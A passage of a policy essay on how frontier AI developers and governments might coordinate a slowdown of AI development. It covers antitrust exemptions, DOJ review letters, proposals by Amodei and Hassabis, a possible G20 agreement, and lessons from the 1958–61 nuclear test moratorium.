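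Naming the rivals, the limit and the date would make a conditional offer more believable, but also make it look more like a proposal to restrain trade. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. A company could reduce the risk by adding a condition that the agreement takes effect only after Congress or the antitrust authorities have approved it.

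### Exemptions and official guidance

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill in July 2026 that would let companies coordinate in some ways. According to PRIA's summary, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, companies could share information and agree on "limited delays or restrictions" to address defined security risks. They would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, and a court could stop conduct that harmed competition or made the risks worse. A House amendment offered by Representative Bob Latta, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), also covers strategies that involve delay.

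The Senate bill's sponsors seem to have had something smaller than a general pause in mind. *One Pager* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) cites Chinese labs that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of Anthropic's models. Companies that detect such attacks hesitate to coordinate a response because they are unsure of the law. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports the bill for a similar reason. It would also be hard to describe a year without any frontier training as a limited delay.

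Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But a company that sincerely wanted to slow down might well ask for both, because an agreement could take effect before a new regulator started work. Ferguson would have more reason for doubt if the companies accepted the exemption and then fought the regulation.

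Companies had little official guidance in 2026. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had withdrawn their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and told businesses to consult the statutes and case law, according to the American Action Forum. In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and they accepted comments until 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) used the inquiry to ask for "safe harbors", or categories of AI safety work that companies could do together without fear of prosecution.

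The acting head of the antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, said in April that he wanted America to be an AI giant but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported. The division took a more useful step on 8 July, when it restarted its business review letters. A company describes what it plans to do, and the division says whether it would expect to object. Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice* (2026) explains the programme.

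Most of the specialists whom the Chamber consulted in November opposed an exemption but wanted guidance, and several suggested these letters. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that harm competition. The lawyer Evan Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies already have more room to work together than the debate suggests. The companies could therefore send the division a draft agreement and ask for a letter. However, a favourable letter would describe only the department's intentions and would not stop customers from suing. The companies would need a statute to prevent such suits, and even an American statute would not bind Europe's antitrust authorities.

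### Laws and regulators

A law that limits every developer avoids most of this difficulty, since the companies don't have to agree with one another. Amodei published an early outline of one in November. Parekh summarises its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess a model's risks whenever they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
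2. The government or licensed outsiders test models, with the power to block both training and release.
3. Companies admit embedded evaluators.
4. Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. The government blocks models that pass set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The waiting period would matter more as AI research accelerated. If a new model takes six months to develop and a 90-day wait delays its successor by the full three months, each generation takes nine months, or 50% longer. If AI systems cut development time to one month, the same wait would make each generation take four months, or four times as long. However fast research became, only about four models a year could each help build the next. With Anthropic's present 14-day wait, the limit would be about 26. These figures overstate the delay, because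 researchers could keep using the older model while they waited.

Amodei's outline describes in some detail who would be bound, what they would have to do and how compliance would be checked. It is vaguer about when a blocked company could resume, because somebody would have to decide how much extra safety "matches" a gain in capability. American companies would no longer need to make conditional offers, since none could gain a lead by refusing to join. The plan would not bind a developer that trained its models in China.

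Hassabis proposed a different kind of institution in July 2026. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he wants a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The industry would pay for it, but most of its board members would be independent. At first, developers would volunteer their models for tests up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

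The body Hassabis proposed could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Axios does not report what evidence would trigger a slowdown, how long it could last or whether a company could refuse. Without those details, it is unclear whether the body could impose a slowdown or only discuss one. Government supervision might reduce the antitrust problem, since courts have given some closely supervised financial bodies immunity from antitrust claims. A voluntary group of AI companies could not count on the same immunity.

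At Davos, Hassabis said a pause was no use unless the whole world agreed. His July plan needs less agreement because it relies on access to the American market. The tests would apply to every frontier model, wherever it was developed, so a Chinese developer that wanted American customers would have to comply. But a developer that didn't want American customers could keep training, and any developer could use an untested model for its own research before releasing it. Hassabis hoped to have the body working before the end of 2026.

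### The British initiative

Only governments can bring Chinese and American developers under the same rule. The British prime minister hopes to reach an agreement through the G20 in 2027, but the group decides by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. At best, a summit could start negotiations on a treaty, with a deadline and a list of questions to settle.

Britain has brought China and the United States together on AI before. In November 2023, both were among 28 countries that signed a declaration at Bletchley Park. It recognised the potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm from frontier AI, but did not limit anyone's research. A G20 declaration that specified what must stop, how compliance would be checked and when work could resume would be a much bigger step, even if it left the exact numbers to be agreed later.

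Campaigners are trying to build public support for an international agreement to slow AI down. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands one.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Governments have stopped a dangerous technology on condition that their rivals did too. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing. It reserved the right to resume if the United States and Britain carried on. Both countries went ahead with tests they had already planned.

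That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret tests. They recommended a worldwide network of about 170 monitoring posts on land, backed by ships and inspections. On 22 August, the day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of treaty talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own. Britain made a similar offer, and the talks opened on 31 October.

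Both countries rushed to test before the deadline. The United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada in the seven weeks before the talks, and the Soviet Union resumed testing. It tested twice more in the first days of November, after the talks had begun. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer. He could have ended the moratorium in its first week, but he held off on testing, and the Soviet tests stopped.

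Nobody built the monitoring network. Each government relied on its own seismometers, instruments that picked up pressure waves, and aircraft that collected radioactive dust. These could reliably detect a large explosion in the air, but a small one underground could be mistaken for an earthquake. The negotiators could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The Soviet Union eventually offered three a year, while the United States wanted between 12 and 20. Both sides also continued weapons research. American scientists at Los Alamos ran about 35 experiments with nuclear yields so tiny that the government did not count them as tests.

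Eisenhower let the formal American commitment expire at the end of 1959, but promised to give notice before testing again. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not resume testing unless the West did. France had made no such promise and exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960. Relations worsened that May, after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and a summit in Paris collapsed.

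In the summer of 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists to prepare for new tests. At the end of August he announced that testing would resume, and the first explosion followed on 1 September. The Soviet Union carried out more than 50 tests that autumn, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but needed until April 1962 to begin a new series in the atmosphere.

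The halt lasted almost three years without a treaty, inspectors or a penalty, longer than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. This is some evidence that a conditional pause can begin before every detail is in place. But the side that secretly prepared to resume gained a lead of months over the other side. An AI pause would carry the same danger if a developer could stockpile chips and plan its next training run while the others paused. A rule requiring notice before resuming, with inspectors to look for preparations, would reduce that danger.

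In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left underground tests legal, largely because the three governments could not agree on how to check for them. An AI agreement might similarly begin by restricting the largest training runs and leave out small experiments. That compromise would be weaker than the test ban, because small experiments can produce methods that make the next large run far more powerful.

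The comparison also fails in other ways. Other countries can detect a large nuclear explosion from their own territory, while a training run leaves few signs outside the data centre. In 1958 three governments could order their own weapons laboratories to stop, whereas most frontier AI developers are private companies with shareholders and customers. The newcomer, France, needed years and a national programme to build a bomb, but an AI company a few months behind could reach the frontier during a pause.

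The biggest difference between a halt to nuclear testing and a halt to AI development may be how much a cheater could gain. By 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union could already do each other terrible damage, so a few secret nuclear tests would not have let either dominate the other. But one secret training run might let an AI developer dominate its rivals, if superintelligence gave its owner the decisive advantage that Amodei fears.
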